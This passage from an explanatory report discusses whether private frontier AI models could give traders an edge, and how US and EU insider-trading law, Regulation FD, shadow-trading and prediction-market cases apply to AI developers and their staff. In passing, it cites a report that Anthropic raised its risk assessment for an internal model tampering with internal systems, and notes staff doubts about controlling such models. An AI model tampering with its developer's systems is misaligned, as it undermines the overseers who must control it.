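If so, it did not have the model to itself for long. In late May Anthropic said it would offer models with similar abilities to all customers within weeks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). It launched one, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, nine weeks after introducing Mythos Preview. In October it let more vetted security professionals test its most powerful models with fewer safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens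 Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Having fewer safeguards helps with finding weaknesses in a network but probably not with estimating what a share is worth.

Developers also have models that no customer can use. In August Anthropic disclosed two successors to Claude Mythos 5, Model 1 and Model 2. Its staff used Model 2, the stronger one, heavily to write software and automate engineering work. Anthropic called it a "noticeable improvement" but a smaller leap than Mythos Preview, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). In November Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that some staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

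Open-weight models are at the other end. Anyone with enough hardware can download and run them. They suit a fund that wants to adapt a model to its own data without sending that data to a developer. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best commercial ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, first among open-weight models.

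### Could a stronger private model earn money in markets?

The argument that it could has five premises:

1. Somebody has a model stronger than any that other traders can use.
2. The model is better at estimating what assets are worth, and not only at writing software.
3. Its owner has the data, capital and trading systems to act on those estimates.
4. The gains exceed the trading costs and last long enough to collect.
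5. The owner's own rules and the law allow it.

If all five hold, the owner resembles the single informed trader in Kyle's model.

It is well established that stronger private models exist, but less certain that they forecast better. Anthropic's *Announcements* describes Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, as setting a new bar in finance, so general progress seems to help with financial work. But much of that work, such as summarising accounts or building a spreadsheet, has answers that someone can check at once. Share prices give slow and noisy feedback, and Taylor's complaint about the lack of good examples to learn from may apply to stronger models too. Still, a model that is very good at programming and statistics could test many more ideas than human researchers can, and reject the false ones more carefully.

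Few organisations have both a private model and everything else they need to trade with it. An AI developer has the model and a lot of computing power, but it would have to buy market data, hire traders and build up records of trading costs like those Jupiter has collected over decades. A large developer could afford this, though it would take time. JPMorgan Chase had capital, data and early access to Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had provided the model for securing software.

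Differences in trading costs can outweigh the advantage of a better model. In Lopez-Lira and Tang's test on news headlines, GPT-4's portfolio earned 5 basis points a day more than GPT-3.5's before costs. At GPT-4's rate of trading, a trader with the weaker model could have made up the difference by buying and selling about 2.6 basis points more cheaply. This comparison somewhat understates GPT-4's advantage, because its returns were also much steadier. A new private model might also have a larger lead than GPT-4 did.

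Time is another obstacle, because the owner must find out whether the model's forecasts work before risking much money on them. Old data can mislead, since the model may remember what happened. Live trading avoids this but takes months to separate skill from luck. By a common statistical standard, the average return should be at least two standard errors above zero. For a strategy with steady odds, this takes

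years of trading needed = (2 / yearly Sharpe ratio)²

GPT-4's ratio of 2.97 before costs would take over five months to distinguish from luck, and the ratio of 1.29 that remained after a cost of 10 basis points would take about two years and five months. Mythos Preview was exclusive for nine weeks, so a bank trading on it in that period would have had to accept a large risk that the results were luck.

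A developer has more time with each model than its customers do. If it always has a stronger model than the ones it sells, it keeps its lead even though each model is exclusive only briefly. Similarly, in high-frequency trading, being faster than rivals matters more than absolute speed.

A developer probably would not want to trade. Banks and hedge funds are among Anthropic's customers, and they would be less willing to share their data and methods with a company that traded against them. Anthropic also began presenting its shares to investors in November 2026, ahead of a stock market listing. Listed companies have to report their profits, so large trading gains would be hard to hide. If staff doubt that they can control a model well enough to release it, they also have good reason not to connect it to a brokerage account. But a developer that kept its strongest models private would lose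 the income from selling them, which would make trading more tempting.

An employee could use an internal model to trade in a personal account, which would risk far less money but be harder to notice. How much this matters depends on what the developer allows and how closely it logs the model's use. Insider-trading law matters too, since staff may know about an unreleased product that will move other companies' shares.

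SC Media describes uses of Model 2 in software engineering, not trading. But outsiders could hardly tell from a firm's results whether it was trading with a private model, because a good year could equally come from skilled staff, better data or luck.

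## What the law says about unequal access

No US law requires traders to have the same information or equally good software. Whether a trade counts as insider trading depends mostly on where the information came from and what the trader owes the people who supplied it. An employee of an AI developer can therefore break the law by trading on information that an outsider could legally use after working it out independently.

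### Material, non-public and in breach of a duty

Congress has never defined insider trading. The courts built the offence from a general ban on fraud in the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and from Rule 10b-5, which the SEC issued under that Act. Broadly, people break the law if they breach a duty of trust or confidence by trading while aware of material, non-public information.

The SEC's *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000) sets out how courts define "material" and "non-public" information. Information is material if it would probably matter to a reasonable investor deciding whether to buy or sell. For an event that may never happen, such as a merger, courts consider both how likely it is and how large its effect would be. A 20% chance of a takeover that would raise the share price by 40% is worth about 8% of the price, so it is probably material even though the deal will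 most likely fail. Information is non-public until someone distributes it in a way that makes it available to investors generally, so a filing on the SEC's website is public even if hardly anyone has read it.

The third element, the requirement of a duty, protects analysts. A company's executives owe a duty to its shareholders, and a lawyer or banker owes one to clients and employers. Since 1997 the Supreme Court has also accepted that outsiders commit fraud if they secretly trade on information that someone entrusted to them. But a person who understands a public report better than everyone else breaches no duty by trading on it. The SEC contrasts profits from access to company insiders with profits from "skill, acumen, or diligence".

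A market maker loses as much to a trader with an excellent forecast as to one with a stolen earnings figure, but the law treats the two traders differently because of how they got their information.

### Companies may not tell favoured investors first

Before 2000, some US companies warned selected analysts and funds about their earnings before telling the public, and it was unclear whether this was illegal. Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure") ended the practice. The SEC received nearly 6,000 comments on its proposal, mostly from individual investors, almost all of whom supported it. The SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, said the rule would bring investors of every size "into the information loop", according to the agency's *Commission Votes to End Selective Disclosure* (2000).

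The rule applies when senior officials, or others who regularly speak to investors for the company, give material non-public information to brokers, investment advisers, funds, or shareholders who are likely to trade on it. If they do so knowingly or recklessly, the company must tell the public at the same time. If they do so by mistake, the company has until 24 hours after a senior official realises the mistake or until the New York Stock Exchange next opens, whichever is later, so a company that discovers a mistake on Friday evening has until Monday morning.

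An executive who privately assures an analyst that earnings will match the forecasts has probably broken the rule, even without revealing a number, because the analyst is now more certain than everyone else. But a company may give an analyst a minor fact even if it completes what the SEC calls a "mosaic", a picture that is material only as a whole. The SEC said it did not want to discourage analysts from finding significance in facts that an ordinary investor would overlook.

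Regulation FD covers only what companies disclose about themselves. It does not apply to a firm that photographs car parks, a university that surveys households or an exchange that sells a faster data feed. It exempts foreign companies, and private investors cannot sue under it. It also does not help anyone interpret what a company publishes. Everybody can read the transcript of an earnings call, but a fund may have software that compares it with the previous forty.

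Critics expected companies to stop talking to analysts for fear of misjudging what was material. In response, the SEC narrowed the rule to disclosures made to market professionals and people likely to trade, and said it would not punish honest mistakes in close cases.

### When selling alternative data became fraud

In September 2021 the SEC (2021) brought its first case against a seller of alternative data, App Annie, which estimated how often people downloaded and used mobile apps and how much money the apps made. Companies gave App Annie their confidential figures because it promised to combine and anonymise them before using them in a statistical model.

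From late 2014 to mid-2018, according to the SEC's order, App Annie used individual companies' real figures to adjust the model's estimates. Suppose the model estimated a game's quarterly revenue at $80 million and the company's confidential figure was $100 million. Moving the estimate to $97 million would make it much more valuable to a fund that wanted to trade before the earnings announcement. App Annie suggested such trades to its customers, while assuring them that it had respected the companies' conditions and had controls against misuse.

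App Annie paid $10 million and its co-founder, Bertrand Schmitt, paid $300,000, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC's case was that App Annie had deceived both the companies that supplied the data and the funds that bought the estimates. It did not object to the price of the data or to the small number of buyers. A satellite company that counts cars at a retailer's stores has made no promise to the retailer, so it can sell the counts to a single hedge fund.

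### An AI that works out a merger

Suppose a fund's AI notices that one company's jet has flown to a rival's home city four times in a month, that the rival has stopped buying back its own shares, and that a law firm known for mergers has registered a web address combining the two companies' names. The AI estimates a 30% chance of a merger, and the fund buys the rival's shares.

Ozemhoya asks in *Artificial Intelligence's New Wave on Wall Street… But Is It Fair?* whether machine learning could produce material non-public information. Literally, it could, because a fund using it may reach an important conclusion that nobody else has. But the fund has breached no duty, so trading on that conclusion is lawful. The SEC's rule on takeover bids made directly to shareholders is stricter because it requires no breach of duty, but even that rule covers only information that comes from the companies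 involved or people working for them.

An employee of the law firm could not legally make the same trade. Prosecutors have charged a former employee of the law firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore with trading on its clients' confidential deals, including Paramount Skydance's $110 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, according to Law360's *Ex-Cravath Staffer Charged With Insider Trading*.

Trading on confidential material can be illegal even when the trader has to infer the key facts from it. In the 1970s Vincent Chiarella, who worked for a financial printer, deduced the names of takeover targets from documents that omitted them, then bought the targets' shares. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1980 because he owed no duty to the people who sold him the shares. Today prosecutors would argue that he had cheated his employer and its customers, and they would probably win.

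If a fund's AI reads everything the firm holds, including one confidential email among ten thousand public documents, the fund can't easily show that the email didn't affect its trades. Under another SEC rule from 2000, a trade generally counts as based on confidential information if the trader was aware of that information. The rule does not address whether a fund is aware of a document that only its software has read.

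The answer also changes if a company makes the inference about itself. Ozemhoya imagines a bread maker whose AI correctly predicts that wheat prices will double, and whose executives then sell their shares. Every input may be public, but the forecast is the company's secret and the executives owe a duty to the shareholders. The executives would probably be breaking the law, while an outside fund trading on the same forecast would not.

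### Paying to get the same data sooner

US federal law generally allows a vendor that owns its data to sell it to some clients before others, as long as the vendor doesn't mislead anyone about the order. Clients who pay for the early copy have the owner's permission to use it, so they don't breach a duty of confidence.

State law may be stricter. New York's inquiry into the early sale of the Michigan consumer index relied on the state's Martin Act, which lets the attorney general pursue fraud without proving an intent to deceive. Wu and colleagues report that the university said the arrangement was legal and noted that private money paid for the survey. Harvey Pitt, a former SEC chairman, thought it raised problems of fairness and disclosure. Thomson Reuters agreed to give up the two-second lead, so no court ruled on whether the arrangement was legal.

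The case would be different if the data were a company's own earnings release. Regulation FD requires companies to publish in a way designed to reach the public broadly without excluding anyone. A company that knowingly used a distributor with a faster tier for hedge funds would have trouble meeting that requirement.

### Trading on an unreleased model

Suppose an employee of an AI developer learns that next month's model will do most of what a listed software company's products do, and bets against that company's shares. The information is confidential and probably material, but it comes from the developer, not the company whose shares are being traded.

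In 2016, Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation, learned that Pfizer was about to buy the company. He bought options on Incyte, another drug company, whose shares rose when the deal became public. Lawyers call this shadow trading, and Panuwat's is the leading case. A jury found him liable in April 2024, and the judge fined him three times his profit, according to *Shadow Trading Conviction Draws Maximum Penalty* (Baker and Erroll, 2024). The case is on appeal.

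The case depends heavily on Medivation's staff policy, which banned employees from using its secrets to trade shares in "another publicly traded company" and then listed examples such as competitors and suppliers. Panuwat argues that the list was complete and that Incyte was not on it. At the hearing on 11 June 2026, one judge called the SEC's reading a "stretch", while another doubted several of Panuwat's arguments, according to Akin Gump's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026). The law firm thinks that even the judge most sympathetic to Panuwat might only order a new trial. If the SEC wins, the Ninth Circuit would be the first federal appeals court to accept the theory, according to The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading*.

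Whether an AI developer's employee is liable could therefore depend on the developer's policies. OpenAI's policies forbid staff to use confidential information "for personal gain, including in prediction markets", according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. That wording doesn't list specific companies, so there is no question of which ones it covers.

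The developer itself could probably make this trade legally, even though its employee could not. The information belongs to the developer, so trading on it would deceive nobody, unless the developer had learned part of it in confidence from a customer or partner.

Prediction markets offer a more direct bet through contracts that pay a fixed amount if a stated event happens, such as a company releasing a model by a certain date. In December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. GPT-5.2 came out on the 11th, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them, according to Drew in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. The timing alone doesn't prove that they had inside information. But WIRED reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using its confidential information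 on prediction markets.

US authorities began to prosecute such trades in 2026. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and similar contracts, brought its first such case against a soldier accused of betting on a secret military operation (DLA Piper, *DOJ and CFTC bring insider trading charges involving event contracts*, 2026). In May prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer. They allege that he looked up confidential data in an internal tool, risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket in seven weeks and made about $1.2 million (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). He allegedly bet on which celebrities would top Google's yearly search rankings (Sidley, *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited*, 2026).

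The charges rest on commodities and wire-fraud law, so they don't depend on Google having listed shares. An engineer at an unlisted AI developer could face the same charges. Akin Gump's *DOJ and CFTC Bring New Insider Trading Cases in Prediction Markets* (2026) advises private companies to review their staff rules too.

These cases concern facts that an employer kept secret. It is less clear how the law would treat an employee who used an unreleased model to analyse public reports and then traded on the result. The employee would probably break company rules and might misuse the employer's property. But the trade would be based on public facts, and a court would have to decide whether the model's answer was confidential information.

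### The European approach

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which took effect in 2016, restricts trading based on the kind of information a trader has instead of the trader's duty. Inside information is precise, non-public, related to a company or its securities, and likely to move the price significantly. Anyone who has it may not trade on it if they know, or ought to know, that it is inside information. According to the regulation's preamble, research based on public data is not in itself inside information, but information may qualify if the market routinely expects its publication and it helps to set prices. This is a fair description of a major consumer survey.

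| Trade | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A train passenger overhears executives discussing bad results and sells the shares | Usually lawful, since the passenger owes them no duty | Unlawful if the passenger should have realised what it was |
| A fund's AI infers a merger from public traces | Lawful | Lawful |
| A client pays for a market-moving survey two seconds early | Generally lawful under federal law | Possibly unlawful |
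| An AI developer's employee bets against a software company before a release | Depends on the duty to the employer | Unlawful if the information is precise and likely to move the price |

EU companies must publish inside information as soon as possible, although they can delay in some circumstances. US companies have no such general duty. Since June 2026, EU companies no longer have to announce the intermediate steps of a long process, such as merger talks, which leaves more unannounced steps for software to detect.

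EU rules have covered algorithmic trading since 2018. Firms must test their trading programs, be able to shut them down, limit their orders and tell regulators that they trade this way. Exchanges must offer space for traders' servers on fair and non-discriminatory terms, so a small fund can rent the same space as a large one if it can afford it. The rules aim to prevent malfunctions and manipulation, and they do not limit how much better one firm's analysis may be than another's.

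### One price feed for Europe

European shares trade on many exchanges, and until recently investors who wanted to see all the prices had to buy and combine many feeds. A consolidated tape merges these feeds into a single one. The United States has had a consolidated tape since the 1970s.

On 27 July 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, authorised EuroCTP to run a consolidated tape for shares and exchange-traded funds. Retail investors, academics, civil society groups and regulators can use it for free, and others pay a reasonable fee, according to ESMA (2026). The TRADE's *EuroCTP secures ESMA authorisation to operate EU shares and ETFs consolidated tape* (2026) reported that EuroCTP planned to start on 14 September, and the Romanian newspaper Bursa covered the launch the next day in *Premieră pe bursele europene* (2026). The EU has also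 chosen tape operators for bonds and for derivatives traded outside exchanges. Analist.be's *Transparent Markets Europe geselecteerd als EU Consolidated Tape Provider voor OTC-derivaten* reported the derivatives choice in July, when the operator still needed authorisation.

With the tape, a saver who pays €50.10 for a share can check whether another exchange was offering it at €50.02. The tape won't help the saver trade ahead of the fastest firms, because it has to collect prices from many cities before sending them out, and those firms will still buy feeds directly from each exchange. EuroCTP is owned by 15 European exchange groups (ESMA, 2025), which sell these feeds and so have some reason to keep the tape from becoming a good substitute for them. ESMA supervises EuroCTP directly, which may limit this. In October 2026 EU countries agreed that ESMA should also take over supervision of major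 financial markets (Euronews, *EU countries agree to shift major financial market oversight to ESMA*, 2026).

### The US rule on brokers' software

The SEC's most ambitious proposal on AI dealt with a broker's advantage over its own customers. Suppose a trading app detects that a customer trades twice as often after seeing a list of fast-rising shares. If the broker earns money on each trade, software that maximises revenue will keep showing the list, whether or not the customer profits.

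In July 2023 the SEC (2023) proposed requiring brokers and investment advisers to look for such conflicts in their technology and eliminate or neutralise any that put the firm's interests first. The commissioners voted 3–2 along party lines, and the two Republicans objected that the rule was too broad and might stifle innovation, according to NAPA, a US association of retirement-plan advisers. The proposal's definition of technology covered any algorithm, model, "correlation matrix" or similar method that predicts or guides investment behaviour (Seward & Kissel, 2023), so the rule could have applied to simple tools as well as AI.

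The SEC withdrew its proposed rule on predictive data analytics in June 2025, along with more than a dozen other proposals. The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) says that any future rule would need a new proposal. The Insured Retirement Institute, an industry group, welcomed the decision because it had expected heavy compliance costs, according to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*. Brokers must still act in customers' best interests when they recommend an investment, but the proposal would also have covered software that steers customers without recommending anything, and perhaps the trading agents that brokers began to offer in 2026.

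Other regulators have mostly applied their existing rules to AI. In 2024 ESMA told firms that use AI to serve retail clients that their usual duties still apply. In 2025 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority said it did not plan extra rules for AI. The same year IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, published a report on AI's uses and risks in markets but left recommendations for later.

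### Remedies and the reward for research

Any measure that narrows an information advantage may also reduce the reward for gathering information. This matters because, as Grossman and Stiglitz showed, nobody will pay for research that earns nothing. But the objection is much stronger against some measures than others.

Releasing data to everyone at the same time reduces inequality in speed. It hardly discourages research, because someone who buys a survey early has discovered nothing that the public won't learn seconds later. The survey's producer can argue more convincingly that selling early access helps to fund the survey. Thomson Reuters, for example, paid the University of Michigan a fixed fee plus an amount that depended on revenue from the index. If a ban made a useful survey unaffordable, everyone would know less. Traders with the fastest computers would also keep their advantage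 under equal release unless exchanges changed how they match orders, for instance by using batch auctions.

Making public data cheaper reduces inequality in access to data, but the effect on incentives depends on who produces the data. Exchanges generate prices as a by-product of trading and would not stop if they earned less from selling them, but a satellite company might stop collecting images. Suppose it spends $2 million a year on images and sells them to ten funds for $300,000 each. If a regulator capped the price at $30,000, the company would need 67 buyers to cover its costs, and each would value the images less because so many others had them. The case for intervention is therefore strongest for prices and official records, and weakest for data that somebody collected at their own risk.

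Machine-readable filings reduce differences in computing power and in the ability to interpret reports. When a company labels each figure in a standard way, a small investor's program can find the company's debt without expensive software. A fund that has spent years building such software loses part of its lead, but its work largely duplicated its rivals' work, so society loses little if others don't have to repeat it. Language models can now read unlabeled reports, which makes labels less necessary, though labels still prevent errors. A standard company identifier could have stopped the chatbot in the Spanish test from confusing Amadeus IT Group with Amadeus Fire. The EU is building a single public website for company information, the European Single Access Point, which should open in 2027.

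Disclosure of AI use would do the least for an investor without good tools. Most hedge funds already use AI, so investors would learn little about a fund's skill or computing power from being told that it does too. A detailed public description would be more informative, but rivals could copy the methods it described, so the incentive objection is strong here. Confidential reports to a regulator would avoid most of that problem. If funds had to name the models and data suppliers they rely on, the regulator could see whether many funds were likely to make the same mistake at once.
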